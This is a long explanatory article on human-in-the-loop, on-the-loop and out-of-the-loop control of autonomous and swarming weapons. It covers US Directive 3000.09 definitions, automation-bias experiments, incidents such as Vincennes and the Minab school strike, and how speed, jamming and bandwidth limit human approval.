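# Removing humans from the kill loop in networked autonomous weapons

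## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by the person who switched it on. Such weapons existed before the public debate about them. The US Navy has had one since 1980, a gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. Newer examples are mostly drones that use cameras and software to recognise a vehicle, track it and steer into it. Armies have begun to link these drones so that the drones can share data and divide targets among themselves.

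Officials, soldiers and campaigners usually describe the human role in autonomous weapons by saying that a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result, which militaries call the kill chain.

### One drone strike, step by step

The usual American version of the kill chain has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, a surveillance drone circles over a road behind the front, and its camera picks up a shape under some trees (find). An operator zooms in, judges that the shape is an armoured vehicle and marks its position on a digital map (fix). The camera stays on the vehicle as it drives off (track). A commander watches the video, considers whether the vehicle is a lawful target and who else is near it, and orders a strike (target). A pilot flies a second drone, packed with explosive,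 into the vehicle (engage). The surveillance drone's video then shows whether the vehicle burns or keeps moving (assess). If it keeps moving, the commander may order another strike, and this return to an earlier step turns the chain into a loop.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington find that even a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with one drone involves three to six people. These include the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

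Software can take over one of the six steps while people carry out the rest. Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition and navigation aids as already routine in Ukraine. A drone that homes in on a vehicle by itself after its radio link fails has no pilot for the last few hundred metres, but a commander still chose that vehicle as the target. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on who decides to attack the particular vehicle, not on how many steps are automated.

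### Three positions and three official categories

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report in favour of a ban by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, gives the standard three-way division. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the attack. In the example, the commander would have to say yes before the drone attacked. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The drone would find the vehicle and start its dive, and the commander could call it off. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, and no person can intervene. A crew would launch the drone towards a stretch of road and learn later, if at all, what it had hit.

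Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the supervisor was in effect out of the loop. In its research on Mantis, a German gun system for protecting military bases, it found a description of an operator who "only has to monitor" the engagement, but could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. Without that power, the operator would be a spectator rather than on the loop.

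The United States sorts weapons by a different scheme, which it set out in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) One type, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, lets operators intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

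| Position of the human | What the person does about an attack | Category in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves it beforehand | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Out of the loop | Nothing after activation | Autonomous, without supervision |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the terms in much the same way. The terms match imperfectly in two ways. First, "in the loop" suggests that a person approves each attack separately, but an operator may select a whole group of targets at once, so a semi-autonomous weapon can carry out several attacks on one human decision. Second, most public debate treats a person on the loop as a safeguard, but the Pentagon still classifies a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon.

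### Why the line runs through "select and engage"

The Department of Defense allows software to run nearly the whole kill chain in a semi-autonomous weapon. The software may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition to the target. The operator must still choose the individual target or specific target group.

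A "specific" target can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships, but not a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack tanks of a certain model has therefore not selected a specific target.

The definition covers only systems that both select and engage targets without a person in between. Software that selects targets but cannot engage them produces suggestions, which a person may reject. A homing missile engages a target but cannot select one. When one system does both without a person in between, a program's output determines what is destroyed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories rest mainly on the operator's role, so a crude device can be autonomous and a sophisticated one semi-autonomous.

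The 2023 text shortens the 2012 text's "human operator" to "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion, but also that the new glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The change is therefore smaller than it looks, and the definition of "operator" becomes important once software starts sending commands to weapons.

### Which decision the loop covers

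US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it does. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 revision of the policy directive, treats this belief as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz reports that the drafters left it out on purpose. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also writes that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

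The belief persists despite the correction. In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department official gave a statement to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said that under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

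That is wrong as an account of the text, but the official may have had something true in mind, because "the loop" can refer to decisions at different levels. Horowitz separates an operational loop from a tactical one. In the operational loop, a human always authorises the use of force, approves the mission and sends out the forces. In the tactical loop, a human may or may not decide on each particular attack. Horowitz imagines a future uncrewed combat aircraft with orders to destroy enemy bombers. A commander has approved the mission and is accountable for it, but the aircraft identifies bombers and fires at them by itself, so the commander is in the operational loop but not the tactical one.

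Horowitz would rather speak of human responsibility than of loops, because the image of a loop suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons lack. An artillery shell, for example, can't be recalled once it is fired. But someone is responsible for the use of a rifle, a cruise missile and a thousand drones alike, so the term "human responsibility" doesn't distinguish between them. A simpler fix is to keep the loop wording and specify the decision, as in "in the loop for each attack" or "in the loop for the mission".

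The United States has explicitly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, a promise that people wrongly read into the directive. The government's 2022 nuclear policy review, quoted by Horowitz, applies this promise to all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

### Four weapons against the definitions

The AIM-120 AMRAAM is a radar-guided missile that fighter aircraft fire at other aircraft, often far beyond the pilot's sight. The pilot picks a target on radar and launches. The missile flies towards the target's expected position, switches on its own radar for the last stretch and homes in on what it detects. No one confirms that this is the chosen target. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because the Department of Defense includes "lock-on-after-launch" munitions in that category, as long as crews follow tactics that "maximize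 the probability" that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. The AMRAAM's classification therefore depends partly on how pilots use it, and their tactics can't guarantee that it will home in on the right target.

Horowitz imagines a successor to the AMRAAM that searches for its target with computer vision and that nobody can overrule after launch. He sees the smarter seeker as the difference between the two missiles, but the classification depends more on who selected the target. If the pilot had already picked out the aircraft, the new missile is semi-autonomous, like the AMRAAM. If the pilot fired it into a patch of sky where enemy aircraft were likely to be, the missile made the selection and is autonomous.

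The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and dives into them, without needing a network or modern AI. Its crew chooses the area and the class of target, but may not have known that the particular radar it hits existed. Because nobody selects the individual radar, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

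The Phalanx, a close-in naval gun from 1980, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Navy says it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, which is the whole kill chain. According to Horowitz, a human normally controls the gun directly, and the operator switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can handle. A human is therefore in the loop before the switch and on the loop after it, provided the operator can still shut the gun off in time. The Pentagon counts weapons with both modes as autonomous.

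In 2012, Human Rights Watch classified guns like the Phalanx as "automatic", a step short of fully autonomous. It reasoned that an automatic machine runs through a programmed sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous one can operate in an open environment. The Pentagon's definition makes no such exception for automatic weapons. People who disagree about whether autonomous weapons have existed for decades or barely exist yet are often using these two different definitions.

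Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which raise a different problem. Just Security describes them as able to recognise and track targets on their own and to hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has advertised them with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive explained that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator still decides whether it attacks, which puts the human in the loop. (The interview is a company's account of its own product, and by now an old one.)

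Under the directive's wording, a drone can fit both categories. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, which is a test of ability. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected, which is a test of purpose. A drone with the abilities of the Altius and a rule against using them meets both definitions. The Department of Defense's rules on reviewing new weapons resolve the overlap in favour of purpose, by treating a weapon as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously. Administrators can work with this rule, but it means that a new order or a change of settings can move a weapon from one category to the other without changing the hardware, and an outsider looking at the drone could not tell. Some of the dispute over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously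 in Libya comes from this problem.

### Swarms, and a formation that scattered

Unlike the weapons described so far, which act alone, networked autonomous weapons exchange data and adjust their actions to one another. For example, if one drone has already dived at a vehicle, the next targets a different vehicle. A swarm is a large group of networked machines that coordinate among themselves instead of having an operator steer each one. Fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are therefore not a swarm, even if the pilots coordinate well by radio.

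In a network, different machines can select and engage a target. One drone detects a tank, and a program on a server or another drone assigns it to a third machine, which attacks it. Under the directive, an operator is a person, and no person selected the tank, so the network as a whole selects and engages without an operator. The attacking drone on its own works like a semi-autonomous weapon, because it only strikes the target it was given.

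Bondar and Mande at CSIS want the Pentagon to state in its definition that an "autonomous weapon system" includes the software that chooses targets as well as the munition. The existing definition arguably covers that software already if the whole network is treated as the weapon. However, the directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that fuses sensor data and assigns tasks might count as one of those.

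Just Security describes a harder case that doesn't depend on a trick of system architecture. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones against it. The directive lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so at launch the swarm is semi-autonomous and a human is in the loop. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up and taken cover. The question is whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

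Whether the human selection still holds depends on what links a tank under a tree to the formation the commander saw. If the reconnaissance drone never lost sight of the vehicles and passed the position of each to the swarm, the selection holds, because the software is only tracking and identifying, which the directive permits in a semi-autonomous weapon.

Suppose instead that nobody watched the tanks scatter. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so in the worst case the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. The swarm would search that area for objects that resemble tanks, and some of those it found might belong to another unit or to a crew trying to surrender. The commander would then have selected only a type of target, which is not a specific group under the directive, so a swarm that attacked on that basis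 would have become autonomous in mid-flight. Drawing a boundary around the search area would limit where the drones may attack, but the commander still would not have chosen which tanks to attack.

The swarm could also break off its attack. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. That would settle the matter if the commander had set tight limits, though getting operator input would also require a working radio link. Just Security finds no Pentagon statement on how tightly an operator must define a group, and asks for one.

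The AMRAAM has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In both cases a person selects a target and a machine finds it again later, and the selection becomes less reliable the more the scene can change in between. That gap is short for a missile in flight, but for the swarm it was at least twenty minutes, during which the enemy was trying to make the original targeting information useless.

### Judgment and control

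US policy requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a determination that the use is lawful and careful. Manual control of the weapon is not necessary. The Phalanx operator who turns the switch has exercised judgment in this sense, and so has the commander who sends out the bomber-hunting aircraft.

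The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper the US government called it "a flexible term" and said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. There is a case for this flexibility, since a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles near a village need different rules. But the standard sets no minimum for how much the person must know, how recent the information must be or how many attacks one decision may cover. A 2026 Senate defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, and NOTUS found that the bill does not define the phrase either.

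Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control", meaning that a person should have enough understanding, time and power to govern the use of force. This standard is stricter, because judgment can end at launch, while control suggests that someone can still affect what happens afterwards. Horowitz gives the American objection that the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones. The objection is strong if control means supervision until impact, but much weaker if a commander can also exercise control beforehand by limiting the area, the duration and the kinds of target.

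Supporters of "meaningful human control" have not agreed on which of these they mean, or on how much understanding and time are enough. As with the loop, it is also unclear what the human is supposed to control. Horowitz recalls a senior Air Force official who endorsed meaningful human control of *the use of force*, and he points out that this differs from control of an individual weapon. The commander who sent the swarm after the tanks might have controlled the use of force without controlling each weapon.

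## What human approval adds and when it becomes a formality

Whether a person's decision improves the outcome depends on the conditions in which they make it, though people who demand human judgment or control assume that it does. The person approving attacks is part of the weapon system and can fail, as a sensor or a fuse can. The approval step is worth the delay it causes if the person stops most of the mistaken attacks, but it adds only delay if they approve everything.

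### What the approving person needs

Suppose software, instead of an operator, has picked out the shape under the trees from the earlier example, and a request to attack it appears on a commander's screen. To catch a mistake, the commander needs information that does not come from the same software. A box labelled "armoured vehicle, 94%" does not provide that, but the raw video or a call to a nearby unit might. A second program that draws on the same database helps less than it seems to, because an error in the database will affect both programs.

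Five seconds is long enough to read the label and press a button, but not to check the label by studying a video, looking for a clinic on the map and waiting for another unit to reply.

The commander also needs the authority to reject a target. A commander who can approve a target alone, but needs a superior's permission to reject one, has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

The reviewer must also be willing to refuse a strike. This is harder when superiors count strikes per day, or when the last two hundred targets all looked fine. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who inflict it as well as its targets, and that "authorization and routinization" make this worse. Roughly, an order from above makes the choice feel like someone else's, and repetition makes it feel ordinary. Their argument draws on the history of systematic killing,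 so it gives reason to expect that reviewers will seldom refuse, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### A thousand proposed targets

In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are mistakes, such as ambulances or farm trucks labelled as military vehicles. Without human review, the weapons attack all 100. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes leaves 40. A reviewer who has five seconds per target and catches 10% leaves 90. With either reviewer, an official could truthfully say that a human had approved every attack.

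Careful review takes a lot of staff time. One person can review a list of 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half at five seconds per target, but needs about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes per target.

Reviewers also reject correct targets, so a catch rate means little without knowing how many correct targets the reviewer rejects. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct ones, 45 enemy vehicles escape attack, and some of them may go on to kill soldiers, but the share of mistakes among the attacks that go ahead falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the hurried reviewer rejects 10% of the correct targets as well as 10% of the mistaken ones, 810 correct targets and 90 mistakes remain. A tenth of the attacks are still mistakes, the same share as would be expected from rejecting a tenth of the targets at random.

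Whether it is worse to wrongly approve a target or wrongly reject one depends on the situation. A tank that a reviewer wrongly spares may turn up again an hour later, but nobody can undo a strike on an ambulance. For a ship under missile attack, the reverse is closer to true, because a single missile that the reviewer wrongly rejects as a target may sink the ship.

The check is also worth less as the software improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are mistakes, the careful reviewer prevents six mistaken attacks and still rejects 5% of the correct targets, or about 50.

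### Approving and vetoing

So far the reviewer has reached every target. Suppose instead that time runs out after 700, and that the remaining 300 include 30 mistakes. If the weapons need approval, they attack none of those 300. The military loses 270 correct targets, and the only mistaken attacks are the 28 that the careful reviewer missed among the first 700. If the reviewer has only a veto, the weapons attack all 300, and mistaken attacks rise to 58.

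If the operator doesn't respond, an attack that needs human approval is blocked, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. This is the practical difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and it matters most when the operator is overloaded, distracted or cut off from the weapon.

A supervisor also needs enough time to veto an attack before it happens. This veto window might be several minutes for a drone that circles before it dives and a few seconds for a gun that shoots at missiles. If the window is too short for the supervisor to understand the situation, they can only let everything through or stop everything.

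A small design choice can turn approval into a veto. If every target on a list starts out ticked and the reviewer only unticks the ones they reject, every attack goes ahead when the reviewer does nothing, even though officials may still call the process approval.

### Automation bias and wandering attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms of it: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Someone who approves targets is mainly exposed to errors of commission, because they may approve a wrong target on the list. Someone with a veto is more exposed to errors of omission, because the attack continues if no alarm prompts them to stop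 it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Long monitoring makes omissions more likely because a person watching a reliable machine has little to do. Their attention drifts, and eventually they no longer know the situation well enough to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and have linked it to accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Better targeting software can make a supervisor less prepared to catch a wrong target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

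*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such advice. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most test rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

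In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. The estimated probability of changing it on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, because people who know a little about AI can feel they understand it before they know its limits.

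The curve measures reliance rather than error, though, because people who change their answers to follow correct advice are right to do so. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so it was reasonable for them to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. The adjustment matters because the cadets were much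 better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates the distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, and keeping an answer in those rounds is not a rejection. The paper describes a filter that keeps only advice contradicting the participant's first answer. But the cadets received AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier rounds, or roughly 520 rounds, and the comparison uses 516.

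The result on wrong advice is more solid and is encouraging for human review, but the cadets worked under favourable conditions. They could check the advice against a picture and a guide, and they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A person who reviews proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first. The cadets also faced no danger and had no superior waiting for the next strike. The study could not measure errors of omission because of its design.

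Experiments outside the military suggest that people are less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the result. Of the studies gathered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Soldiers who review targets are more like the experts, but they can still be short of time or afraid to refuse approval.

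### Vincennes, Patriot, Lavender and Minab

In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. A human made the decision to fire, and later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, as O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgment. This doesn't establish how clearly the system presented the identification, and a crew under stress can misread correct data. On this account, though, the failure lay with the people in the loop, who were under too much stress to make good use of the system's information or their authority to hold fire.

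The machine's error is clearer in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, which the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings then let through. The organisation had established this habit, so neither the software alone nor simple inattention by the crews explains the deaths.

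Lavender is a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. The quality of the human review is disputed. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, in a footnote that leaves the wider controversy aside, think this was "likely incorrect". They rely on a later newspaper investigation and say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. That would shift the problem from the reviewers to the commanders. If a commander sets the threshold so that one target in ten is wrong, a reviewer can reduce that error rate only by rejecting targets that the commander's policy allows.

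The most recent case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and in July the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by the end of November, according to O'Connor.

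Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week the first damage assessments pointed to US responsibility. Unnamed officials also told Cohen that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. A check against public information could have raised the alarm, because the school had a website and had been visible online for years, as Reuters showed in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

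AI's role in the Minab school strike has not been established. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets, and O'Connor reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Several news outlets have cited over-reliance on AI as one cause of the school strike. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March only that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. An old record can put a school on a target list without any AI, though faster software may also have left people less time to notice the old record. The unreleased findings might settle this.

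If Cohen's sources are right, people with the authority to stop the Minab strikes had a warning and went ahead, which makes Minab a failure of human approval regardless of what the software did. The target was a school, which could not move, so the target itself was no reason to hurry.

The military also learned from the strike more slowly than it could have. Analysts normally do a third, more thorough damage assessment, but Cohen's sources say that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, sees the biggest risk in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine decides. Without that check, nobody knows how many of the 1,000 targets were wrong or how many of the mistakes the reviewers caught.

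### Strengthening approval or dropping it

People draw opposite conclusions from this record. Some think militaries should repair the approval step. Kahn and colleagues think training can reduce automation bias, and cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify the machine's output independently. A military could also mix test targets with known answers into the queue and measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, much as airport security tests its screeners with false images of weapons. US Central Command, which runs the Iran campaign, has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The extra AI will help only if it draws on different and newer data than the system it checks.

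The other conclusion is that approval often protects so little that removing it does little harm. In the example, dropping the hurried reviewer adds ten mistaken attacks per thousand targets, but it also saves time and restores the correct targets the reviewer rejected. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, took a more moderate position along these lines. It urged states debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations to focus less on human control as a process and more on the outcome, meaning fewer mistaken attacks, and proposed a wider safety net with human control as only one part.

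CNA is right that the number of mistaken attacks is what matters. But the case for removing human approval assumes that reviewers will be hurried, and haste is sometimes a choice, as it seems to have been at Minab. The case for removal also needs evidence that the machine does well alone. A fully autonomous weapon using the same outdated database would have attacked the same school. Human approval also affects the pace of fighting and who answers for a death, and a count of caught errors doesn't measure these effects.

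The balance also depends on where the weapon is used. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse a sensor. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, objects to them in close combat on the ground. A child crouched by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from behaviour and context. Ramos holds that AI only matches patterns and "structurally cannot" replace this judgment, however much data it gets. Ramos bases this strong claim on the nature of ground combat, without comparing error rates.

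In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, Ramos mistakenly approved shots that wounded two American Rangers. Ramos's platoon was moving along a smoky ridge when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos had the authority to refuse permission to fire, but the reports all agreed, and the snipers and gunners may well have been looking at the same figures. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants machines to inform such decisions without making them. An autonomous weapon acting on the same reports would probably have fired too.

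## How speed, jamming and numbers strain human approval

Human approval can fail even when the reviewer has good information and is willing to refuse. Fast missiles can leave too little time to decide, jamming can cut the link to the weapon, and large numbers of weapons can create more requests than the reviewer can get through. The weapons don't have to coordinate to cause these problems. One missile can be too fast for a crew, and forty drones that share no data can still overwhelm the person who reviews their targets.

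### Seconds left for a decision

When a missile flies at a ship, the crew has as long as the missile takes to arrive, which is its distance divided by its speed. Machines use up part of that time. The radar has to detect the missile, software has to tell it apart from a flock of birds or an airliner, and an interceptor has to fly out to meet it. The person who approves the shot gets whatever is left:

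*time for a human decision = distance ÷ speed − detection time − classification time − interceptor flight time*

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. Classifying it takes 15 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes another 15, which leaves the crew 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

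Even that overstates the time available, because it assumes the interceptor hits the missile just as the missile reaches the ship. A crew that wants to destroy it 1.5 km out loses another 5 seconds. Leaving time for a second shot, in case the first misses, would use up most of the remaining 15 seconds.

The crew gets only the time left after the machines' steps, so a small change in the missile's speed or in the time the machines need can shorten or lengthen that time a lot. If the missile flies at 400 metres a second instead of 300, the crew has 7.5 seconds instead of 20. At 600 metres a second, the missile arrives in 25 seconds, but the machines need 30, so removing the human would not save the ship.

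The crew can also gain time. If an aircraft's radar detects the missile at 25 km, the crew has 53 seconds instead of 20, and software that classifies it in 5 seconds instead of 15 adds another 10 seconds. Automating one step can therefore leave time for a human to decide at another.

Drones are slower than missiles, but Ukraine's air defence has recently faced a sudden increase in their speed. In September, *Russia’s New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) put Ukraine's interception rate at more than 90% for Russia's propeller-driven Shahed-type attack drones, but at roughly 60% for newer jet-powered models that fly about twice as fast. The rate for jet drones then recovered, and on 30 September the Ukrainian air force reported that it had shot down or jammed 84% of them (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed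 drones*, 2026). Some units still reported around 80% in late October (Euronews, *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress*, 2026).

Human approval was probably not the reason the jet drones got through. A drone detected 30 km away arrives in ten minutes at 50 metres a second and in five at 100. If an interceptor needs three minutes to launch and reach the drone, the crew's margin falls from seven minutes to two. That is a serious loss for a crew that must track the drone and guide the interceptor, but it still leaves time for a 20-second approval.

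In electronic warfare, machines already react too fast for anyone to approve each action. Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, told Atherton, a journalist at the defence news site C4ISRNET, that humans "just won't be able to keep up" with software that constantly scans the radio spectrum and jams what it finds. But human approval matters less here than in an attack on a vehicle with people in it, because the software targets signals.

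The argument from speed is much weaker for planned attacks, because the attacking side chooses when to act and can usually wait. In missile defence the enemy sets the deadline, and a crew that has not decided by then gets hit.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study by Bondar, includes an account from an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone. Before a mission, the operator receives a document of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the target and the mission minute by minute. The target may be more than 1,250 km away, so the flight alone takes over six hours at an assumed 200 km an hour. Speed is therefore no reason to skip human approval of such a target.

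Moving vehicles fall in between. A truck on an open road may reach a wood in under a minute, so a reviewer who wants two minutes may lose it, but that usually does far less harm than failing to stop a missile. If the truck carries rockets and is about to fire them, attacking it is also a kind of defence, and the stronger argument for acting without human approval applies.

### What an approval sends over the radio

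Approving a distant attack takes two messages. The weapon sends an image or other evidence, and the person sends back a decision. The decision needs only a few dozen bytes for a yes or no, a target number and a code that proves the message is genuine. The image is hundreds or thousands of times larger.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) to develop software for groups of drones in places where jamming makes remote control impossible. It planned for a poor link to the human commander. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, told Atherton in 2018 that the specifications allowed developers no more than 50 kilobits a second for messages back to the commander. Scharre compared this to a 1990s modem and estimated it could carry a snapshot of a military object "maybe every other second".

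That works out at 100 kilobits (12.5 kilobytes) per snapshot, enough for a small, coarse picture. Live video usually needs a megabit a second or more, at least 20 times CODE's assumed rate. If twenty drones share the link equally, each can send one snapshot every 40 seconds.

A link with little bandwidth can still carry approvals, but the operator sees a low-resolution still image and the software's label instead of raw video. A human stays in the loop but has little chance of catching a mistake.

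Jamming can cut the link altogether. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The effect depends on the distance from the jammer to each receiver, because radio power in open air falls with the square of distance. For a drone 200 metres from a jammer and 10 km from its operator, the noise arrives 2,500 times stronger than a command sent with the same power. The operator's receiver is 10 km from the jammer and may still work, in which case the operator can see the drone's images but can't send a decision back.

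CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, and larger ones with a much longer range. Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's drone forces, complained that Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings also block signals. A supplier can weaken the connection too. Restrictions on American satellite services exposed Ukraine's dependence on US technology, and Euronews reports that this threatens the country's recent progress against jet drones.

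Staying connected is also dangerous for the operator. Sensors can trace radio emissions back to a drone and its control station, according to an article on communication within drone swarms from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. An operator who keeps transmitting so that they can veto an attack may therefore give away their position. Optical links, which use a narrow beam of light, are harder to intercept or jam than radio. Some drones already carry them, mainly to communicate with the ground, but optical links between drones are still at an early stage.

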